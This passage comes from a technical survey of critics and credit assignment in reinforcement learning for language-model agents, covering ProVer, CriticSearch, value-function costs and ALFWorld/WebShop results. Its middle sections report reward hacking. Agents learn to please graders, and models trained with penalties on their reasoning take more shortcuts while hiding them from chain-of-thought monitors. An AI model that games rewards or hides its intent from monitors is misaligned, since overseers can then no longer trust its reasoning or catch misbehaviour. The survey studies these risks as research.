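| Sonnet 5 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 | 67.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 78.6 |
| Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 82.1 |

Random guessing would find the right step in roughly 11% of the short logs and 3% of the long ones, so the strong models clearly get some information from the logs. But they still miss the step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones. The percentages imply that the test had only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single log on the long ones.

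These scores may understate what a hindsight grader can do. The small models' scores match those Zheng and colleagues report for inspecting one step at a time. If the large models also inspected one step at a time, they judged each step before reading what came next. The scoring is also strict, because a model gets no credit for naming a later decisive error.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a linear classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to pick out the faulty step. It was right for 47.6% of short logs and 28.6% of long ones, whereas the best of three prompts reached 14.3% and 7.1%. They conclude that the model has the answer internally but doesn't output it. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so it may also have picked up regularities such as where in a log errors tend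 to occur. Their other method uses labels only to find the relevant parts of the network, then strengthens the connection between those parts and the output. This raised accuracy to 30.2% and 10.7%.

Training a model to find errors is the more common approach. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. The same paper shows how to test an ordinary step grader on this task, by taking the turn it grades lowest as its answer. AgentRx does not train the judge. Instead, a language model writes rules that a correct run should follow, and the system checks every step against them and passes the results to the judge.

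### ProVer: measuring the effect of a proposed segment

A judge that often picks the wrong turn can still be useful if the trainer checks its choice. ProVer, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a language model only to choose which part of an attempt to measure.

Its training groups contain eight attempts at a task, and it works on groups with one, two or three successes. It gives a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the shortest successful attempt and previews of the failures. The judge can search the failed attempts and read parts of them in full. It looks for a mistake that several failures share, then picks the shortest stretch of the successful attempt that avoids or solves it. The stretch can be up to four turns long and can't include the last turn.

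The trainer then restores the situations just before and just after the segment, including the state of the environment. The current policy continues eight times from each. If $\hat V_{\text{before}}$ and $\hat V_{\text{after}}$ are the two success rates, every turn in the segment gets the advantage

$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \max\big(\hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}},\ 0\big).$$

All other turns keep the GRPO advantage. Suppose three of eight shopping attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 (ProVer doesn't divide by the standard deviation). If the judge picks the click that opens the right item, the success rate should rise from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the click's advantage becomes about 1.2. A wrong click in a successful attempt keeps its 0.625, because ProVer never takes credit away from a mistake.

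VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had already measured credit by sampling continuations from the boundaries between reasoning steps. For an agent's attempt with 40 turns, eight continuations per turn would take 320 extra runs. ProVer needs 16 runs for each segment it checks. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, these runs increased the policy's token output by 2.4% on ALFWorld, 11.6% on WebShop and 16.8% on SearchQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia.

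The paper compares ProVer with several alternatives for training Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. One, GRPO with larger groups, used as many extra attempts as ProVer. Another, SPO-chain, divided successful attempts into fixed thirds and measured each third's effect.

| Method | ALFWorld 2B | WebShop 2B | SearchQA 2B | ALFWorld 4B | WebShop 4B | SearchQA 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
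| GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, larger groups | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| SPO-chain | 75.9 | 47.8 | 27.7 | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| ProVer | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

ProVer's average is 5.4 points higher than GRPO's with the smaller model and 4.3 points higher with the larger one. The extra attempts don't explain these gains, since larger groups didn't help on average. The paper's error ranges come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so they probably understate how much the results would vary with retraining.

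ProVer also checks judges' choices against measured effects, which is rare. On SearchQA, it reports how often a chosen segment had a positive estimate, and repeats the training with other judges and with random segments.

| Who chose the segment | Positive estimates (%) | Average length in turns | Agent's SearchQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.5 | 2.38 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72.4 | 1.25 | 43.5 |
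| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.2 | 1.45 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.5 | 1.18 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5 | 1.03 | 43.8 |

Every judge found useful segments at least about three times as often as random choice, even though the random segments were longer. Choosing well also seems to matter for training. With random segments, the 4B agent averaged 59.7% over the three benchmarks, slightly below GRPO's 60.1%, so measurement alone didn't help. But the judge with the most positive estimates, GPT-5.4-nano, produced the weakest agent of the four judges. The paper suggests that the larger GPT models may have more closely followed the instruction to choose the shortest segment, which is harder. The test has only 400 questions, so most of the differences between judges could be chance.

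A segment can get a positive estimate without helping. Suppose a segment changes nothing and the agent succeeds half the time before and after it. With eight continuations on each side, the estimate is still positive 40% of the time. These errors would cancel over many segments if ProVer also used the negative estimates. Because it discards them, a useless segment gets an average bonus of about 0.1. The paper acknowledges this bias. It proves that the raw difference in success rates is an unbiased estimate of the segment's effect, but notes that the proof doesn't extend to the final training update. The estimate also can't show which turn in a segment mattered. ProVer needs an environment that the trainer can restore, but without one, logs may not contain enough information to identify credit at all.

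### Correcting a critic's confidence

The critic in *Critic Experience Bank* judges an action before it happens. Its prompt includes up to two productive and two unproductive cases similar to the current one, each with its hindsight label and the critic's earlier confidence. The label is a majority vote over five readings of the finished trajectory. If the critic was 90% confident that opening a kettle's page would be productive, but it turned out to be a detour, the prompt can include that mistake when the critic judges a similar click.

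The paper measures calibration error, the average gap between the critic's confidence and how often its judgments are right. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the past cases reduced GPT-5.4's error from 0.318 to 0.176. With correct labels instead of hindsight labels, the error would have been 0.169, so the hindsight labels gave 95% of the possible improvement. On the phone tasks in AMEX, they gave 61%.

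This doesn't mean that 95% of the labels were right. Only 19% of GPT-5.4's steps on Mind2Web counted as productive, but the critic started out far too confident. Almost any set of past cases would show it that most steps fail, and even cases chosen at random reduced the error to 0.218, about 70% of the full improvement. The critic's ability to rank good steps above bad ones improved much less. It scored a productive step higher than an unproductive one 67% of the time without past cases and 70% with them.

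The paper trained no agent, but it tested whether the scores could help catch mistakes. In a simulation, a perfect reviewer corrected the three steps in each Mind2Web task that the critic was least sure of. This raised task success from 2.1% to 23.7%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative critic. A reviewer who knew where the errors were would have reached 34.9%.

### When an agent trains on the grades

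An accuracy test uses attempts from an agent that hasn't trained on the grades. Once training starts, the agent does more of whatever the grader marks Good, including anything marked Good by mistake, so a rare fault can become common. Suppose one search in a hundred only repeats the question, and the grader always marks those searches Good by mistake. A test of 80 searches would contain no such case 45% of the time, and a single case would lower the measured agreement by only about one percentage point. But if the grader marks other searches Good less often, training will make these searches more common.

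Both *CriticSearch* and the ProVer paper mention the risk that agents learn to please the grader. *CriticSearch* argues that a simple choice between Good and Bad leaves less room for exploitation than a more detailed score. Neither paper isolates this risk in an experiment, though some of their results are consistent with it. In the ProVer comparison, the 2B agent scored 39.2% on WebShop when trained with CriticSearch and 42.5% when trained with GRPO alone. In *CriticSearch*, the final agents also performed worse when the critic had more weight. Ordinary grading errors could also explain both results. A clearer sign of exploitation would be grades that keep rising during training while task success stalls or falls.

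One defence is to limit how much credit the grader can give, as CriticSearch and RePro do. But an agent trained with CriticSearch can still earn the full credit with a single search that only looks useful.

ProVer has a stronger defence against agents that learn to please the grader, because its judge awards no credit. An agent might learn to write segments the judge favours, but apart from sampling noise, a segment earns a bonus only if continuations from it succeed more often. With the same language model as judge and critic, ProVer's average was 5.2 points higher than CriticSearch's for the 2B agent and 2.1 points higher for the 4B agent. This supports measuring a segment's effect on success, though the two methods also differ in which turns they credit and how much.

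### Grades that reach the agent's reasoning

Clearer evidence that agents learn to please a grader comes from training that penalized a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

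Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main passage on this Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, features that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. Judged by its reasoning alone, the model seemed to have improved, because it used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts.

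Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the first run, although this is only one comparison between small runs.

OpenAI researchers deliberately produced the same pattern in *CoT Monitoring*. They had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by coding agents, and it caught much more when it could read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs. But when training directly penalized suspicious reasoning, agents could learn to "hide their intent while continuing to misbehave" (quoted from the paper in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

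Such accidents can also affect production models. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical forum post, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

Hindsight critics can create the same pressure without any accident. CriticSearch's critic also reads the agent's thoughts, and its grade for a turn applies to everything the agent wrote in that turn. Suppose the shopping agent opens the wrong kettle in two attempts. In one it writes that the kettle matches the description, and in the other that it isn't sure. If the critic tends to grade the confident version higher, training teaches the agent to sound confident, whether or not it chooses better kettles. *Critic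 Experience Bank* also shows its grader the agent's reasons for each step, but no agent trains on those grades.

Trainers can reduce this pressure by giving the critic only the actions and the environment's replies, as Google's comparison run hid the reasoning from the penalty. They can also apply the grade only to the action, not to the reasoning before it, as SERL does with its teacher's adjustments. Hiding the reasoning may make some grades less accurate, because the reasoning can show whether the agent opened a page to compare two products or by mistake. The OpenAI result suggests giving the reasoning to a separate monitor instead and keeping that monitor's findings out of the reward.

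## What a critic costs to train and run

A critic uses memory and time on graphics processors (GPUs) that could otherwise run more attempts. More attempts also make training less noisy, so a critic has to improve the agent more than extra attempts using the same resources would. A critic requires memory, computation, enough data for its predictions to become helpful if it is trained, and engineering work.

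### Memory

A model that only reads and writes text needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter. A model in training needs about 16, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), because Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes, keeps several extra numbers for every weight. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the sum is:

| What the trainer stores | Bytes per parameter | Total |
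|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| High-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 112 GB |

A value function as large as a 7B policy therefore adds 112 GB, not counting activations, the intermediate results a model keeps while it computes gradients. A frozen critic of the same size adds 14 GB of weights and some working memory while it runs. The frozen 30-billion-parameter critic in *CriticSearch* takes about 60 GB. HCAPO adds no second model, because the policy scores its own actions.

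*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, estimates that dropping the value function frees close to half of a run's memory. That is correct if memory holds only two models of equal size, both in training, but activations and text generation also need memory. *Unlocking the Critic* trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a value function of the same size on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, and compared this with a run in which the value function was frozen. Freezing it saves 14 bytes per parameter, or 7 GB on each GPU, which is 44% of the memory for the two models. Peak memory per GPU fell by 9.4 GB (29%), from 32.4 to 23.0 GB. The other 2.4 GB came from activations that the run no longer had to store for the frozen model.

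### Computation

Reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. A value function does both, so it needs about eight. A frozen critic that reads the attempt once needs about two, but it may also have to generate a verdict. A short verdict adds little arithmetic to a long attempt, but it can still take a while because the critic generates one token at a time.

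A trained critic lengthens each training step but doesn't double it, since the agent's own attempts usually take up much of the time. In *Unlocking the Critic*, updating the value function took 151 of the 582 seconds per step, or 26%. In *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), predictions and updates with a full-size value function together took 25.6% of each step on ALFWorld and 27.8% on WebShop.

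A hindsight critic can add little to training time. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with HCAPO on four or eight H20 GPUs, they measured its scoring pass at about 8.3% of training time. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the agent's prompt included only its two most recent observations and actions and never exceeded 4,096 tokens. Scoring could take a larger share of the time for an agent that rereads a long history at every turn.

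*CriticSearch* reports seconds per training step, and Yeo and colleagues report how much time HINT-SD saves compared with OpenClaw-RL, which gives feedback on every turn. The table shows these measurements on the same scale, but their baselines differ.

| Method | Policy and hardware | Compared with | Change in time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function in training | 4B, eight A100s | The same value function, frozen | +38% |
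| HCAPO's scoring pass | 1.5B to 7B, four or eight H20s | No scoring pass | +9% |
| CriticSearch, 3B critic | 3B, eight H100s | No critic | +16% |
| CriticSearch, 30B critic | 3B, eight H100s | No critic | +30% |
| CriticSearch, 7B critic | 7B, eight H100s | No critic | −3% |
| CriticSearch, 30B critic | 7B, eight H100s | No critic | +23% |
| HINT-SD | 4B, one H200 | Feedback on every turn | −56% |

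In *CriticSearch*, adding a critic of the policy's size cut the time per training step from 114.7 to 110.9 seconds for the 7B policy but raised it from 68.4 to 79.5 seconds for the 3B policy. The paper's conclusion that such a critic adds almost no training time therefore holds only for the 7B policy. According to the paper, the 7B run was faster because an agent trained on the outcome alone makes more redundant searches, so its attempts take longer. With the critic, the agent searches less, which saves more time than the critic takes. These attempts had at most four searches and 4,096 tokens of context, so the critic had little text to process.

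The HINT-SD figure is relative to a slower, more memory-intensive way of giving feedback, not to training without a critic. HINT-SD cut the time per step 2.26-fold, from 84.8 to 37.5 seconds, and peak memory from 126 to 85 GB. Yeo and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The 16 bytes per parameter therefore apply only to the added weights, so the model's training state is much smaller than the memory calculation above suggests.

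### Data and engineering

A value function has to be trained before it helps, unlike a frozen grader. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used 16,000 attempts and about 50 GPU-hours to pretrain one for agents that work in a computer terminal. For short maths answers, 3,200 attempts and half a GPU-hour were enough. Several training runs can share one pretrained value function, so the pretraining doesn't have to be repeated for each run.

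In *Unlocking the Critic*, the initial training took 939 GPU-hours, including validation, for 800 steps of ordinary PPO. This produced the critic, which was then frozen and also supplied the reward in later runs. Freezing it reduced a 300-step run from 388 to 281 GPU-hours, so it would take about nine such runs to save as much compute as the initial training used. But that training also produced the policy from which every run started, so the critic accounts for only part of the 939 GPU-hours.

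Engineering effort is harder to measure. According to *What Broke & Why*, a team that drops the value function no longer has to maintain a second network, its optimizer and its training loss, or deal with all the ways the network can drift or fail. Value functions have needed repairs ranging from separate settings of $\lambda$ to limits on their predictions, which suggests that dropping them saves substantial work.

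A frozen grader avoids those problems, but its output has to match the attempt turn by turn, and a missing label could shift every later grade to the wrong action. The prompt in *CriticSearch* repeats the instruction to give exactly as many scores as there are searches. Running the grader also requires hardware or a paid service.

### Making the value function smaller

A language model passes text through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest policy that Chen and colleagues trained, has 28 of them. To make VETTA's critic, they copy the policy's starting model and keep only the embedding (which turns tokens into numbers), the first two blocks and a final normalization step. All of these parts are trainable.

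This critic makes two kinds of prediction through separate output layers. One predicts the agent's future reward before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. The trainer computes an advantage from each and combines them so that the turn-level prediction sets the average credit for the turn:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{token}}_k\right)$$

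Here $k$ counts turns, $j$ counts tokens within a turn, and $\bar A^{\text{token}}_k$ is the average token advantage in turn $k$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much credit may vary within a turn. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.6 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens get 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without subtracting the average, they would get 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and the turn would count more than twice as much.

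Both predictions share the same blocks, so the critic processes each attempt only once. The next table gives the critic's median time per training step, including predictions and updates, for the 1.5B policy.

| Blocks kept | ALFWorld | Share of step | WebShop | Share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 152.0 s | 25.6% | 92.2 s | 27.8% |
| 8 | 60.7 s | 9.8% | 22.5 s | 9.7% |
| 2 | 19.7 s | 3.8% | 7.9 s | 4.3% |

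The two-block critic took 87% less time than the full 28-block critic on ALFWorld and 91% less on WebShop. The ALFWorld comparison is more reliable because both runs used the same machine, while the WebShop runs used different ones. The whole step sped up much less, from roughly 590 seconds to 510 on ALFWorld, estimated by dividing the critic's time by its share of the step. Chen and colleagues caution that these measurements don't show a speed-up over training without a critic.

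A two-block critic should also need much less memory. Each block of Qwen2.5-7B has about 233 million parameters and the embedding has about 545 million, so the critic has about 1 billion parameters and needs about 16 GB for training instead of 112 GB.

Agents trained with the two-block critic, which discards 26 of the 28 blocks, succeeded more often than those trained with the full one. This is less surprising given Shan and colleagues' experiments on maths, in which larger value functions predicted success about as badly as small ones. ALFWorld and WebShop may also be easy to judge, since the agent's prompt lists the available actions and a product page often shows whether the item is right. Two blocks may not be enough to judge a half-finished software repair.

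*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces one large value function with several small ones. It argues that the critic can be smaller because the policy already has its abilities from pretraining. Averaging several critics is a standard way to reduce errors, but it helps little if they all make the same errors, which is likely when small critics start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same attempts. The method therefore divides the attempts at each task among the critics, so that no two learn from the same attempt.

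The paper reports that critics trained this way give reliable estimates and encourage useful patterns of reasoning. The method also uses the uncertainty in their estimates to adjust how the policy learns and explores. Two critics with 1 billion parameters each would need 32 GB of training memory, compared with 112 GB for a single critic with 7 billion. The method was designed for reasoning problems, not for agents with many turns.

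### When a value function is worth its cost

Most comparisons between PPO and GRPO use a single batch size (the number of attempts per update). Wei and colleagues suspected that this explains why the comparisons disagree. In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, they varied the batch size and how heavily PPO relies on its value function.

Their explanation separates two faults in an update. It can be noisy, because it rests on a limited number of attempts, and it can be biased, because the value function makes consistent errors. Larger batches reduce only the noise. Wei and colleagues measure both by direction. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average update and the update that would increase reward fastest, so $c = 1$ means no bias in direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single attempt's update divided by the squared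 length of the average update. With $B$ attempts per update, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. These invented values give the following cosines:

| Attempts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,170 attempts. PPO cannot exceed 0.8, however many attempts it uses. A less biased value function would raise that limit and delay the crossover, and noisier tasks would also delay it.

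Wei and colleagues tested this on four tasks. Two were standard control problems for small networks. In Pendulum, the network swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it controls a simulated runner. Attempts at these two tasks lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. In the third task, Qwen2.5-3B solved maths problems in a single answer of up to 4,096 tokens. In the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B carried out tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. All methods used the same rule for updating the policy, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

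The next table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up with PPO. PPO used the length-adaptive $\lambda$ from VAPO, in which a smaller $\alpha$ means heavier bootstrapping. The final reward's weight at the first step of a long attempt is almost zero with $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% with $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
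| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
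| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO no longer leads from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Maths | GRPO leads from 1,024 | PPO no longer leads from 1,024 | PPO no longer leads from 256 |
| Terminal | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks, and it caught up with PPO sooner when PPO bootstrapped heavily. Measurements in the control tasks support the explanation. As HalfCheetah attempts grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. PPO's updates there were always less well aligned than GRPO's but had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

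In the control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping scored almost the same as PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$. The value function therefore helped mainly as a better baseline. Its ability to identify a mistake within a successful attempt, which requires bootstrapping, added almost nothing in these tasks.

### GPU-hours for terminal agents

On two terminal benchmarks, the untrained agent averaged 18.0%. With 128 attempts per update, GRPO raised this to 29.1% and the better version of PPO raised it to 33.8%. With 512 attempts, GRPO reached 32.9% and this PPO reached 38.8%. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached 38.9% and this PPO reached 39.1%.

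PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and it used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the value function took another 50 hours. Counting all of them toward this one run brings PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. A full-size value function took about the same share of each step in the other measurements, so at this batch size it used its usual share of compute without measurable benefit.

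Wei and colleagues conclude that critics are worth using only at small compute budgets. On 500 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, the better version of PPO reached 62.3% with 512 attempts per update, while GRPO reached 70.8% with 2,048. PPO came within 0.1 points of GRPO on the two benchmarks, which could suggest that critics are useful at larger budgets too, but those benchmarks barely measure what the agent gained from the larger batch.

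The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error ranges reflect only repeated testing. The value function also had access to the grading tests and the target state of the computer, which GRPO doesn't use. In maths, hiding the reference answer and solution from the value function changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but the terminal experiments included no such test. As in the experiments by Hou and colleagues, PPO also covered more tasks per update. With 128 attempts, it tried 128 tasks once each, while GRPO tried eight tasks 16 times each.

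### What expensive attempts mean for both kinds of critic

Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on the terminal tasks. The estimates leave out the processor time of the sandboxes, the isolated computers where the agents run their commands. That time grows with the number of attempts, so including it would strengthen the case for PPO at small batch sizes. Paid tools and language-model judges can add further costs.

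Wei and colleagues tested value functions, not hindsight critics, but their distinction between bias and noise applies to any estimate of credit. A hindsight critic that reduces noise but makes consistent errors should help most when attempts are scarce. With enough attempts, GRPO should catch up, as it caught up with heavily bootstrapped PPO. Tan and colleagues used 128 attempts per update on ALFWorld and WebShop, and at that batch size a value function still clearly helped the terminal agents. HCAPO's lead over GRPO might therefore shrink with larger batches. Written corrections could be an exception, because they can suggest an action that the agent would almost never try by itself.

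If a hindsight critic adds 30% to the cost of each attempt, it has to reduce the number of attempts needed by more than 23% to pay for itself. If sandboxes and paid tools double the cost of an attempt but leave the critic's cost unchanged, the critic adds only 15% and the required reduction falls to 13%. The critic's added percentage doesn't fall in the same way when attempts are expensive because they are long, since the critic also has more to read.

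## Hindsight critics and value functions on the same tasks

Whether a critic is worth using depends on how well the agent trained with it performs. Most direct comparisons between hindsight critics and value functions use the ALFWorld and WebShop benchmarks.

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores with 3,827 tasks in six categories. The agent has to move one object or two, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. In one example from Chakrabarti and Indurthi, the agent has to put a cooled potato on the dining table, so it takes a potato from the table, cools it at the fridge and brings it back. The agent may take up to 50 actions per attempt.

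WebShop is a simulated store with over 1.1 million product pages and about 12,000 requests written by people. A typical request is for a heather-grey tuxedo T-shirt in a youth medium for under $30. The agent must search, choose options and buy within 15 actions. A partly correct purchase earns a partial score, but only a perfect match counts as a success.

Small models trained on these tasks can beat much larger models that are only prompted. Chakrabarti and Indurthi found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with prompting alone, succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks and only 25.3% of WebShop tasks. The best 1.5-billion-parameter agents now exceed 95% on ALFWorld and 80% on WebShop. High scores may therefore partly reflect learning a benchmark's conventions.

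### GiGPO: comparing attempts that reach the same state

GiGPO, or group-in-group policy optimization (2025), is the strong baseline for newer methods. It compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, and also compares turns that start from the same state, such as the same results page. Each of these turns gets a step credit equal to its attempt's final reward, discounted for every remaining turn, minus the average discounted reward for that state. GiGPO adds this credit to the GRPO advantage.

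Half of the eight shopping attempts used to explain GraphHCA succeeded. Four of the eight opened the wrong item, and one of those went back and succeeded. Suppose the other three bought the wrong item and failed. Without discounting, the average reward from the wrong item's page is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. If GiGPO divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, going back gets a step credit of +1.73 and buying the wrong item gets −0.58. GRPO alone would give +1 and −1. GiGPO rewards the recovery more because success is rarer from that page than across all eight attempts.

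The average reward from a page is also an estimate of the value function $V(s)$, so GiGPO has the kind of baseline a value function would provide without using a critic model. Its estimates are noisy because they include whatever happened later. If an attempt opens the right item and then fails, that click still gets negative credit.

GiGPO also needs different attempts to reach the same state, since a state visited only once gets no step credit. Chakrabarti and Indurthi treat two observations as the same state if their text is at least 95% similar. They note that exact matching can leave too few turns to compare, while looser matching can group different situations together.

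### Success rates by method and model size

The table gives success rates for agents trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The first four rows come from Tan and colleagues. The RELACE and GraphHCA figures come from the papers that introduced those methods, and Chen and colleagues tested Turn-PPO and VETTA. Entries with < or ≤ are upper limits implied by the rankings that Chen and colleagues report.

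| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld 1.5B | WebShop 1.5B | ALFWorld 7B | WebShop 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value function | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | None | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | Same-state comparison | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | Hindsight scores | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| RELACE | Hindsight scores, same-state comparison | 96.4 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 82.3 |
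| GraphHCA | Hindsight ratios from counts | 95.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 82.4 |
| Turn-PPO | Value function, by turn | ≤ 86.1 | < 67.4 | 94.3 | < 74.8 |
| VETTA | Value function, by turn and token | 91.9 | 73.8 | 95.5 | 76.0 |

The reported leads of hindsight critics over value functions depend on which version of each baseline a paper uses. HCAPO's reported lead over PPO is 11.0 points on ALFWorld and 5.1 on WebShop with the 7B model, and 32.6 and 17.0 points with the 1.5B model.

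### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Tan and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers and kept their own settings the same as GiGPO's. In their test of HCAPO's hindsight weight, ALFWorld success with the 1.5B model rises from 72.8% at a weight of 0 to 79.7% at 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1. The figures for a weight of 0 are the published GRPO results, so the increase between weights of 0.2 and 1 is better evidence that the added term helps.

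HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is too small to establish which method is better. With the 7B model, HCAPO leads by 0.6 points on ALFWorld, where the standard deviations across three seeds are 2.3 for HCAPO and 1.3 for GiGPO. On WebShop, it leads by 1.0 points, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.2. HCAPO's optional smoothing raises the 7B model's ALFWorld score to 96.9% but adds only 0.2 points for the 1.5B model.

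Tan and colleagues also tested HCAPO on seven sets of questions that require searching. With a 7B model, they report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO. But HCAPO's seven individual scores average 47.3%, only 0.1 points above GiGPO. With a 3B model, they report an average of 44.3% for HCAPO, but its individual scores average 43.5%, compared with 42.1% for GiGPO.

GiGPO's results vary widely between papers. The next table shows the GiGPO score each paper uses, with the new method's lead over it in parentheses.

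| New method | ALFWorld 1.5B | WebShop 1.5B | ALFWorld 7B | WebShop 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 86.7 (+0.3) | 65.0 (+3.5) | 90.8 (+0.6) | 72.8 (+1.0) |
| RELACE | 90.9 (+5.5) | 73.8 (+5.6) | 94.3 (+3.4) | 78.4 (+3.9) |
| GraphHCA | 89.5 (+6.2) | 74.2 (+7.1) | 93.8 (+3.1) | 82.0 (+0.4) |
| VETTA | 86.1 (+5.8) | 67.4 (+6.4) | 90.2 (+5.3) | 75.2 (+0.8) |

With the 7B model on WebShop, GiGPO's scores range from 72.8% to 82.0%. This 9.2-point range is wider than any lead in the table and wider than the 8.6-point gap between HCAPO and GraphHCA, so that gap may be due more to how each group ran its experiments than to the methods.

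VETTA's value function beats GiGPO by about as much as RELACE and GraphHCA do, but Chen and colleagues used some of the lower GiGPO figures. Against the higher figures in the RELACE and GraphHCA papers, VETTA would still be slightly ahead on ALFWorld, but level or behind on WebShop. That comparison is also imperfect because the test sets differ. Chen and colleagues used 500 WebShop tasks, while RELACE's percentages match a test set of 128.

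RELACE's training curves allow a more direct comparison. After 50 steps with the 1.5B model, RELACE reached 51.6% on ALFWorld and 39.1% on WebShop, while GiGPO reached 40.6% and 23.7%. Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA reached GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps. Finer credit assignment may therefore help most early in training, when successful attempts are rare, although RELACE's stronger discounting could also have contributed to its early lead.

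### The PPO baseline is weak

The HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA papers report the same PPO results, so their evidence on trained value functions comes from a single set of experiments. Those experiments may not represent value functions well, because PPO scored 18.4 points below GRPO on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, whereas a good value function clearly helped Wei and colleagues' terminal agents at the same batch size.

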